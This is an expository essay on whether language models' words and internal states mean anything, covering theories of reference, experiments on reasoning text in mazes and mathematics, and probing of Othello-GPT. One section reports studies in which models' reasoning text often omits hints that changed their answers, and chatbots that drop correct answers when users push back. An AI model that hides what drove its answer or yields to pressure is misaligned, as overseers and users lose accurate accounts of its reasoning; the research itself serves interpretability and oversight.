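Suppose a model trains on the article Luke read and prints the same sentence. Neither the model nor Luke has met Peano. The model learned only from strings of letters, but people had already used those strings to refer to things, and that history counts even if the model has no access to it. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the important question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They don't claim to have settled this, and say only that chatbots use language in fairly normal ways and so look much more like Luke than like the ants.

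They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to use it to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. So a speaker can refer to things without having seen or touched anything outside. But Izzy is a person, and we assume he means something by his messages, so someone who thinks reference requires intentions can agree about Izzy and still deny that a model's words refer.

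Hattiangadi and Schoubye take this position. They agree that Luke can refer to Peano, but they point out that Kripke also required anyone who borrows a name to intend to use it for the same person their source did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides it would suit a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor when they call the aardvark by it.

Mandelkern and Linzen had considered several versions of this condition. It can't require speakers to intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. Nor can it require them to think "I mean whoever my community calls Peano", because children use names without thinking this. That leaves a "lightweight" intention, an implicit readiness to use words as one's community does, which Luke has and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it, and warn against holding a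 model to a higher standard than a child.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general readiness to go along with others wouldn't determine which kind of bat Sita is talking about. They add that even an implicit intention requires the right concept. If Lucy knew about the mathematician Peano and then gave her aardvark the same name, she would acquire a second concept, and the concept she used when speaking would determine whether she was talking about the mathematician or the aardvark.

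But the person with the aardvark intends to do something new with the name. This shows that an intention can break the chain, not that continuing it requires one. A model that prints "Peano was Italian" when we ask about mathematicians has done nothing to break the chain. If we had told it about an aardvark called Peano from a zoo in Turin, the same words could be about the aardvark, provided that something in the model connected them with that part of the conversation. Rhee (2026) makes a similar point in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. A chain of use may connect a name to its bearer, but we also need to explain how a model selects what is relevant in context, as when it distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee defends only a derivative kind of reference, which models inherit from the way people use language.

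Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* keeps its meaning, but deny that a model's output inherits meaning in a similar way. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same words and grammar as English but gives the words very different meanings. A model trained on English* texts could end up with the same weights as one trained on English, and print the same sentences. They conclude that models aren't sensitive to what words mean.

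A photocopier would also make the same marks whether a book was in English or English*, and the copy would mean whatever the original meant. The coin detector example fits Mandelkern and Linzen's view that a word's history outside the model fixes its reference, because nothing inside the detector changed when it moved to Panama. Unlike a photocopier, a model can print a sentence nobody has written before. But people also say new things with old words, and English grammar determines what the combination means.

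### Words without mental states

Grindrod tries to do without intentions. Philosophers have theories of how mental states get their meaning and separate theories of how words get theirs. Grindrod thinks that language models fail the usual tests for mental states. A model could learn to predict text in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing, so learning to predict text doesn't by itself connect a model's states to the world. Others have suggested that training on human feedback supplies the connection, because it can reward true answers. Grindrod replied in 2024 that such training was too marginal to make the difference between having meaning and lacking it. This reply is weaker now that developers rely much more on training by reward.

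Grindrod therefore turns to theories of words, including one by Millikan, whose functional-history account also covers language. On that account, speakers and hearers keep using a word in a certain way because it benefits both. For example, people go on making statements partly because hearers often get true beliefs from them. A particular use of a word gets its function from the earlier uses it copies, regardless of what, if anything, the speaker has in mind. Unlike the ants' tracks, which don't copy anything, a model's "Peano" copies earlier uses of the name. People kept using the name because it let them tell one another about Peano.

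Grindrod doesn't want this to apply to every program that reproduces words. A very simple one might choose each word based only on the word before it. According to Grindrod, the function of "Peano" would play no part in explaining why this program printed it, whereas a large model has picked up the factors that lead people to use the name. But the simple program also prints "Peano" only because people wrote about him. If copying is what matters, its "Peano" refers to Peano too, and any true sentence it prints about him is true by luck.

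Grindrod gets a similar result from Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Peano's family and students were producers. They dealt with him in person, so they could add to what people associated with his name. Everyone who learned the name after his death is a consumer but can still use it to refer to him. Grindrod says language models are only ever consumers. This fits a model that has only text, but a system that can examine photographs might notice something about a living person that nobody had written down.

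*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* criticizes this use of Millikan's theory. Even if the theory is true and applies to language models, it leaves open whether a model does anything intentionally, so it can't justify ascribing mental properties to the model. That is correct, but Grindrod chose a theory of words to avoid relying on mental properties. The criticism applies to anyone who infers from a chatbot's sentence about Peano that the chatbot was thinking of him. Stone and Stojnić avoid this mistake. They call meaning "a low bar" and set aside the harder question of whether the chatbot itself means anything.

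### Standing behind a sentence

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, the engineer Joseph Keshet argues that models aren't morally responsible for what they print because they never commit to it. Suppose a model gives "Italian" a probability of 90 percent after "Peano was", "a" 9 percent and "French" 1 percent. If the software picks at random with these odds, it will print "Peano was French" about once in a hundred runs. A person who said this by a slip of the tongue would have meant "Italian" and could correct it. Keshet says the random pick isn't a choice, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of the result.

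Keshet is right about randomness, but it matters less to his argument than his title suggests. Developers can make the software always take the most likely token, and he wouldn't call the result a choice either. His main reason is that a model's states have only derived intentionality. He bases this on Searle's argument about symbols and on the fact that training rewards statistical regularities rather than a grasp of truth.

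Keshet's discussion of commitment is more useful. Someone who says that Peano was Italian has to deny that he was French, and should retract the statement if it turns out to be wrong. Keshet notes that a model may print that people ought to keep their promises and later print a justification for breaking them, and he says it cannot reconcile the two. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that chatbots frequently gave up correct answers when users challenged them, which is evidence that those chatbots weren't committed to their answers. But better training might make a chatbot more consistent, and Keshet would presumably call the result a simulation of commitment. To justify calling it a simulation, he would need to show independently that a model's states can't be about anything for the model itself.

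Keshet concludes that developers, the organizations that use the models, and individual users are responsible for what the models print. This conclusion can hold even if the words have meaning. If a chatbot prints that a living person committed a crime, the person can reasonably complain that the sentence is about them and is false, even if the chatbot meant nothing by it.

If the history of the name is enough for reference, "Peano was Italian" is about Peano even on a screen in an empty room. The sentence has derived meaning, like Searle's French sentence about thirst, and doesn't need a new interpreter each time a machine prints it. But when people say that the chatbot itself meant the mathematician, they usually judge by what a person would have meant by the same words, so for now the interpreter still supplies the chatbot's meaning.

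## The text that reasoning models write before they answer

Many chatbots now write a long text before they answer. A model given a hard arithmetic problem may write several pages of calculations, along with phrases like "hmm" and "wait a minute", before it gives a number. Developers label this text "thinking" or "reasoning", and researchers often call it a "chain of thought". A more neutral name is "intermediate tokens", which means everything the model generates between the question and the answer.

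A reasoning model produces the text before its answer in the same way as any other text, then generates the answer from both the question and that text. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1 on problems whose answers a program could check. The training made attempts that ended in a right answer more likely, including the text before the answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that developers typically don't reward the text itself, so a bad argument that happens to end in the right answer earns the same reward as a good one.

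R1's text reads like a person working something out. The argument in it may lead the model to the answer. But a model that has learned from human writing would probably produce such text even if the argument played no part in reaching the answer, and readers may be supplying the argument themselves, as they supplied a customer's reasons when SAM printed "angry".

### Search records from the wrong maze

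Checking pages of English for valid reasoning is very hard, so Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University used text in which every line has an exact meaning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The intermediate text recorded how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved the maze.

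A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next. For each one, it adds the number of steps from the start to the smallest number that could remain if there were no walls, and it explores the cell with the lowest total. Suppose the cell in column 7, row 4 is five steps from the start, and the goal is in column 10, row 8. At least 3 + 4 = 7 steps remain, so the total is 12. The record has one line for when A* puts the cell on its list and another for when it explores the cell:

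```
create 7 4 c5 c7
close 7 4 c5 c7
```

One network trained on 500,000 mazes with just the right path for each. Another also got the correct search record before each path. For a third network, the researchers shuffled the records, so that each maze came with its own path but the search record of some other maze. They then tested each network on 1,000 new mazes of several kinds:

| Training material | Mazes of the kind used in training | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
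|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% solved | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct records and paths | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped records and paths | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The swapped records helped about as much as the correct ones, and more in the caves. When the researchers trained on grids with randomly scattered walls, the difference was larger, with 89.1 percent for swapped records and 56.2 percent for correct ones. At test time, networks trained on swapped records also wrote a record before each path, but a checking program found none of these records valid for its maze. Most started from the wrong cell or went through a wall.

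In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, accuracy was lower when correct and swapped records were mixed than when all were correct or all were swapped. It was 64.7 percent with a quarter of the records swapped, 61.8 percent with half and 60.0 percent with three quarters. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the text has to be consistent but doesn't have to be correct. For the networks in the table, further training that rewarded only valid paths raised accuracy from 83.3 to 99.5 percent with swapped records and from 79.9 to 89.6 percent with correct ones.

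Text can improve a model's answers without being about the problem. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 frontier models on artificial reasoning tasks and found that meaningless filler tokens helped many of them, by up to 13 percentage points. The extra tokens may help by letting the network do more calculation before it answers.

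The swapped records did much less for a larger model, though. In an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues report giving the same kinds of training to Qwen3-8B, an existing language model with eight billion weights. With paths alone it solved 99.7 percent of the familiar mazes, so records could add almost nothing there. In the mazes with long corridors it solved 78.2 percent with paths alone, 76.6 percent with swapped records and 99.3 percent with correct ones. The researchers call these results largely consistent with the others, since the model still did much better with swapped records than it had before any maze training. But training on paths alone produced about the same gain. In the caves, both kinds of record led to worse results than paths alone.

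### The "aha" moment

Kambhampati and colleagues want researchers to stop calling intermediate tokens "thoughts". They think the habit is wishful, gives users false confidence and sends research in fruitless directions. They cite McDermott, whose renaming test applies here too, since the model would write the same text if developers labelled it G0034 instead of "thinking".

R1's developers were impressed when the model wrote "aha" partway through a problem, as if it had suddenly seen something. This "aha moment" is Kambhampati and colleagues' best-known example. They answer that a person's "aha" marks a change of inner state, whereas the model has no such state and starts its next step with only one more token to work from. This argument overlooks the new activations that the network computes at every step, which could register an error in an earlier line before the model writes "aha".

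There is also some evidence that such words affect what comes next. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning text of nine open models with up to 32 billion weights. The models usually recovered, even from false statements and random characters, but they became less accurate when a paraphrase kept the content and removed expressions of doubt such as "wait". In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan and colleagues replaced individual sentences with fresh ones from the same model and found that sentences about plans and uncertainty affected the outcome more than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations. Neither result shows that any model was surprised, because "wait" may simply be a word that usually comes before a check.

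Kambhampati's group has a stronger case against treating the length of the text as a sign of how hard a model is thinking, as developers often do. On familiar mazes, longer text did go with longer A* searches, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On grids with scattered walls, which the network hadn't trained on, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers removed the walls, making the path trivial, the network solved 5 mazes out of 100 and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

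The group also reports a study in which people who saw the intermediate text or a summary of it were more likely to accept the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This is a good reason to check answers directly, as the group recommends, whatever function the text turns out to have.

Kambhampati and colleagues say that intermediate tokens need not have a meaning people could read, and that where they do, it may be a coincidence inherited from human writing. They suggest treating the tokens as an addition to the user's prompt that makes a right answer more likely. But that description also fits a good hint in plain English, which works because of what it means.

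### Erasing the text and changing it

A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out for each token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read the result back and continue from there. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied a problem that amounts to turning an object repeatedly and working out which of 60 orientations it ends up in. Small networks that wrote down the orientation after every turn were always right, even after 128 turns. When the researchers replaced this text with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as guessing. They also prove that the same will happen to any transformer once such a problem is long enough.

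Filler can still help with problems whose parts a network can work on in parallel. Qwen3-8B solved nearly all the familiar mazes after training on paths alone, so a network can learn to solve those mazes without a search record. They were therefore a poor test of whether the meaning of the text matters when a model needs the text.

He and colleagues also tested four open models on competition mathematics: Qwen3-32B and three models trained on R1's output, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. Replacing the text with filler lowered their accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on a set of 500 problems. On problems from a 2024 American high-school competition, it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the text, but shuffling the sentences changed it by at most 4.5 points.

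That last result is possible because by that stage the model only has to find the sentence that contains the answer. It would be odd if the model were following an argument, because few arguments still make sense with their sentences shuffled. When the researchers kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's text, the model got 33 percent of the 2024 problems right, and the kept half already contained the answer for 38 percent of the problems. If the argument affects the answer, it does so earlier, while the model is still writing.

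Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by changing one step, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. After the change, Google's Gemma-2-9B gave a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3 percent on questions about school and university subjects, and 40.9 percent on hard reasoning puzzles. Jia and Mu changed numbers in the mathematics problems and statements in the others, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But when they changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, the figure was 64.5 percent. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A 7-billion-weight model trained on R1's output was much less likely to follow the error.

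Jia and Mu conclude that the text is decorative on easy problems but helps produce the answer on hard ones. A right answer after a false step doesn't always mean that the model ignored the step. The model may have used the text to correct the error, for example by writing "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". In grade-school mathematics, though, Gemma made such a correction in only 1.6 percent of cases and usually continued with the right numbers without noting the error.

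Changing one step can also have little effect because the same information appears elsewhere. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that removing a single step rarely had much effect, and gives this explanation. A model may also write more than it needs. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer well before the text ends, and that up to 55 percent of the text could be cut with little loss of accuracy.

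Models differ widely in how much they depend on their written steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a test on grade-school mathematics in which the steps were necessary in 91 to 93 percent of cases for two DeepSeek-R1 models, 88 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini and 54 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus needed its steps in at most 15 percent of cases on any of six tasks, although it got 86 to 96 percent of the answers right. Perhaps Claude Opus can solve such problems without writing anything down, in which case its steps are more like the working a teacher asks a good pupil to show.

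### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers also test whether the text includes what led the model to its answer. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark by the user that the answer is probably B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the text mentions the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer in between 39.7 percent of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Young notes that an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for R1. Small differences between such figures mean little, because three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

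Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the intermediate texts but only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed. He suggests that models recognize a hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that an answer is much shorter than the text before it and leaves out most of what that text contains.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the usual way of scoring these tests. In its own experiments, at least 80 percent of the texts counted as unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint, but it argues that a text can leave out the hint and still be faithful. This is right if "faithful" means that the stated reasons had an effect. A hint might lead the model to write an argument for B and then take its answer from that argument. The argument would have caused the answer, even though a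 reader couldn't tell from it why the model had argued for B.

### When a change of meaning changes the answer

A text can read as an argument without causing the answer, and it can cause the answer through something other than its meaning. R1's text reads as an argument. The erasing experiments show that the text causes the answer in open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, at least on competition mathematics. The maze experiments compare differently trained networks, so they don't establish whether the swapped records help cause the answer or only helped the network learn.

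To show that a text works through its meaning, we need to change the meaning and predict the new answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with lists of facts about invented names. In a simplified version, the list contains these facts:

- The teacher of Dax is Wug.
- The doctor of Wug is Blick.
- The doctor of Toma is Fep.

The researchers ask the model to name the doctor of Dax's teacher. It writes "Step 1: Wug" and then answers "Blick". The researchers change "Wug" to "Toma" and let the model continue. If the model ignores the step, it will still answer "Blick". If the change merely disrupts the model, it could answer anything. If the model uses what the step means, it will answer "Fep", the name of Toma's doctor.

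Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88.2 percent of cases. The researchers also kept the words the same and replaced the activations behind them with those from a run in which the step was different. The model then gave the predicted answer in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with 11.3 percent when they put the same activations in a random place. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.8 percent on the activation test, and did much worse on questions that needed six steps than on those that needed two.

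This is good evidence that the text affects the answer through its meaning in one small model on one simple kind of task. Jia and Mu's results suggest the same for Gemma and Llama on harder problems, but a wrong answer after a false step is weaker evidence than a specific answer predicted in advance. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test on the intermediate text of the leading commercial models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users at most a summary of it.

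"Meaning" here covers only what follows from a step, given the other facts on the list. Wug and Toma don't exist, so the test can't show whether a model's words are about anything outside the text. Searle could accept all of these results, since the man in the Chinese room would also hand back a different symbol if someone altered his scratch paper.

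## A game board read out of a neural network

When researchers swapped "Wug" for "Toma", they changed a word that anyone could read, but most of what a language model does happens in its activations, which have no labels. SAM's programmers named its parts before they ran it, whereas researchers studying a neural network look for patterns in its activations and name them after training. Such a name may describe something the network tracks, or only something the researchers were looking for.

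The best-known attempt to tell these apart used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. To tell which moves are legal, a person has to know the whole position, and the color of a disc can depend on many earlier moves.

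Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Its training data included no board positions and did not specify that there was a board, that A4 was next to A5, or that discs had colors. The model learned to predict the next move by training on 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random.

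On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To test whether it had simply memorized games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained another network on the rest. That network's error rate on unfamiliar games was still 0.02 percent.

### Reading the board and changing it

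Li and colleagues then trained probes to work out from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer and can compute more complicated functions. These are the lowest error rates at any layer of each network:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random legal games |
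|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time. Probes on a network with random weights were wrong only about 25 percent of the time, because random arithmetic scrambles the list of moves without destroying all the information in it. With the trained network, the error rate fell to 1.7 percent, and this drop is the evidence that training produced a readable board.

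The network might still have predicted moves without using the board, so Li and colleagues tested this by changing the board. They would take a game in progress, pick a white disc, and adjust the activations in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there. The next layer partly undid the change, so they repeated it at every later layer. Then they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If eight moves were legal, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

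The network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, both measured against the edited board. In another thousand cases, the edited board was one that no legal game could reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorized what to do in those positions, since they never came up in training.

The same method showed which squares mattered for a prediction. In the network trained on random games, they were almost always the squares that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on expert games, as we would expect if it had learned some strategy.

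### "Black" and "white", "mine" and "yours"

Because linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels were the problem. Their linear probes got about 75 percent of squares right when the choices were "black", "white" and "empty". With "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" meant the color of the current player, accuracy rose to as much as 99.6 percent.

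A small example shows how a change of labels can matter so much. Suppose one activation is 1 if the disc on a certain square belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Another is 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when the two numbers are the same:

| Whose disc | Whose turn | Color |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mine) | 1 (Black's) | Black |
| 1 (mine) | −1 (White's) | White |
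| −1 (yours) | 1 (Black's) | White |
| −1 (yours) | −1 (White's) | Black |

A linear probe can read "mine" or "yours" directly from the first number. But no fixed set of weights gives a high total for the first and last rows and a low total for the middle two. In the games Li and colleagues used, about 53 percent of squares were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the color of the rest would be right about 76 percent of the time, close to the linear probes' accuracy for "black" and "white".

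The new labels also made the board easier to edit. To turn one of "your" discs into one of "mine", Nanda and colleagues just added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

The researchers supplied both sets of labels, but they could not choose which set would work with a linear probe. They had expected "black" and "white" to be the sensible choice, and Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". The network limited the choice of labels much more than the logic gate did, where calling 5 volts "1" or "0" worked equally well.

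The network only partly determines how its board should be described, though. A nonlinear probe can read "black" and "white" with up to 98.7 percent accuracy, and editing the board with such a probe works almost as well. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two vocabularies, so both describe the same board. "Mine" and "yours" are better only because they describe the activations more simply.

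Even the simplicity of a representation can depend on which quantities we consider natural. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and contains a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. We could say the neuron represents distance nonlinearly. But the law of gravity uses the squared distance, so we could also say the neuron represents squared distance in the simplest way possible.

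The word "mine" is also misleading, because the network predicts both players' moves and isn't on either side. If we followed McDermott's advice and replaced "mine" with G1, the probe would work just as well, and we wouldn't be tempted to credit the network with a sense of self. "Same color as the current player" would be an accurate name.

Later work found similar boards in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, with up to 99 percent accuracy on a test that didn't use labeled examples.

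### When the probe learns the task

A probe is itself a trained model, so it might learn to compute the board state instead of reading it from the activations. If the activations preserve the whole list of moves, a large enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and reconstruct the board from those moves.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to identify each word's part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog", for example, might always count as an adverb. Knowing English is no help with these labels, and a probe can learn them only by memorizing one for each word. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control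 task its selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes did equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could learn almost anything, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change which part of a network looks most informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

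Researchers still use such controls, often with shuffled labels instead of random ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tested small networks on parity, which means tracking whether a count is odd or even. Probes trained on the real labels were right at least 99.97 percent of the time, while probes trained on labels from the wrong sequences did no better than chance. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying a model's activations from one place to another would succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning text succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by recognizing how early a state came. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main experiments still beat their controls.

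Other researchers have questioned the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74.48 percent on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper challenges the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, so a probe scores worse if it has to do a lot of work to predict the labels. This is close to Dennett's idea that a real pattern allows a shorter description.

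High selectivity may indicate that activations "genuinely" encode a property, as the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* says, but a network can encode a property without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer Othello network from which a linear probe could read the board about as well as from the first layer of a larger network. Editing the encoded board changed the moves in the expected way in a four-layer network, but not in the one-layer network.

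Even the full Othello-GPT doesn't always need its internal board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the complete board. As the game board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions, which suggests that the network uses several methods at once.

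### Matching any network to any algorithm

A probe can't show that a network uses the information the probe reads, so many researchers have turned to interventions. One popular approach compares the network with an algorithm. For example, the next word after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should be "Juana". An algorithm could get this right by checking whether the giver was named first or second, then choosing the other person.

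To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on this sentence and on another in which the first person named is the giver. They copy the part of the activations that is supposed to record "first" or "second" from the other sentence into this one. If they have found the right part, the network should now answer "Kristi". Information is usually spread over many activations, so they first train a map that converts the activations into a new set of numbers, copy the relevant numbers across, and convert the result back.

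Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, then under certain assumptions any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for the same task. This makes the test worthless without a limit on the map's complexity. The main assumptions are that the network is big enough, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible output, every layer has some set of activations that would lead to it. The map can then work like an enormous table. It identifies each input from its activations, looks up what the algorithm would do after the swap, and supplies activations that make the network do the same.

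This closely resembles Putnam's argument about the rock. Putnam could label the rock's states as he liked because they never repeated, and Sutter and colleagues similarly rely on no two inputs producing the same activations. Putnam had also concluded that anything with the right inputs and outputs fits every inner organization that would produce them, and the theorem is roughly the same claim about networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls Sutter and colleagues' argument even stronger than Putnam's. Chalmers had answered Putnam by requiring separate parts that respond correctly to every change, which the rock lacks. But a complicated enough map can create such parts.

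Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that couldn't do the task. Their language models had 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the two largest learn to complete sentences like the one about the mango. With a powerful map, they found an almost perfect match to the algorithm in models of every size before any training, when the weights were still random. A network with random weights has no method for choosing between Juana and Kristi, so the match must have come from the map.

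Such maps aren't always easy to find. The researchers also tried to match three algorithms to a network trained on another task, deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike in the same way. Two matched nearly perfectly, but the third never matched much better than chance, probably because the researchers' map wasn't powerful enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* presents this failure as if it applied to the experiments in general.

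Two results suggest how to recognize a map that does too much. Linear maps matched the largest model well only after the model was trained, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. A powerful map also failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with names it hadn't trained on. If it had found the network's own record of "first" or "second", it should have worked for any names.

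### A verb that depends on the wrong thing

Limiting researchers to linear maps isn't enough to fix the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even a linear map can make a network seem to use a feature that it doesn't use.

One of their examples is a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman takes a plural one ("The woman next to the counter are"). Suppose a network's state is just two numbers. The first is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and it has no effect on the verb. The second makes the verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. The subject is one person in either case, so the second number is always −1.

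Now someone describes the same states by the first number and the *difference* between the second and the first:

| Subject | First number | Second number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Woman | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Man, with the woman's first number copied in | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, we copy only the first number from the woman's sentence and keep the man's difference of 0. The second number then has to become 1, which makes the verb plural. Gender appears to control the verb only because we chose to hold the difference fixed. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found one for this rule in a real language model, using a map only slightly more flexible than the usual ones.

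Nobody would believe that rule, but the team's other example had seemed plausible to researchers. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might store the fact that it has to carry a one. If so, replacing this with "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The team found a map that did this. But when they removed the two directions it used, the model still got 98.8 percent of sums right, compared with 99.1 percent before. They could also use the carry information to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do. They note that a network can sometimes make up for a missing part, so the small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive by itself.

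This criticism applies less to the Othello board, because Nanda and colleagues trained their probe only to read the board, whereas the team trained its map to produce the output it wanted. Editing the network along the directions the probe found then changed the moves. One such direction could happen to have some unrelated effect on the output, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the directions for square after square produced exactly the moves that are legal on the edited board.

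*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that, in a minimal sense, every network that meets the theorem's conditions runs every algorithm for its task, but it denies that every one of these algorithms explains the network's behavior. A good explanation should tell us what the network will do in new circumstances. For example, a model's general method for deciding whether a price falls between two numbers should work for prices in both Canadian dollars and Turkish lira. The paper cites experiments in which finding such a method inside a model helped predict how the model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

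This is a sensible answer, and it limits the observer's role to choosing which new cases matter. Whether a description will get those cases right isn't up to the observer.

### Whether the board is about a board

The same paper adopts three conditions for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information to perform its task, and the state must be able to *mis*represent the thing. Othello-GPT clearly meets the first two. Probes read the board from its internal states almost perfectly, and editing those states changes its moves.

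It is harder to say when the network misrepresents the board. After experimenters edit its internal board, that board no longer fits the moves so far, and the network predicts moves that are illegal in the actual game. We would naturally call this an error, but the experimenters caused it. The network also rarely predicts an illegal move without any edit. We could say that it follows Othello and occasionally makes mistakes, or that it perfectly follows a slightly different game in which those moves are legal. The second description fits the network better, since it has no exceptions. The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests that we might prefer the simpler algorithm, or the one toward which the larger system corrects itself. The second criterion favors Othello, because training adjusted the network toward the moves of Othello and not those of the other game.

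Suppose two people play on a real board while a friend types their moves into the network, and one player forgets to turn over a trapped disc. The network's state for that square will match the rules, not the disc on the table. The state is wrong if it is about that disc, but right if it is about the position that follows from the moves. We can't tell which it is about by examining the activations, just as we couldn't tell from the coin detector's wiring whether it was about quarters or quarter-balboas.

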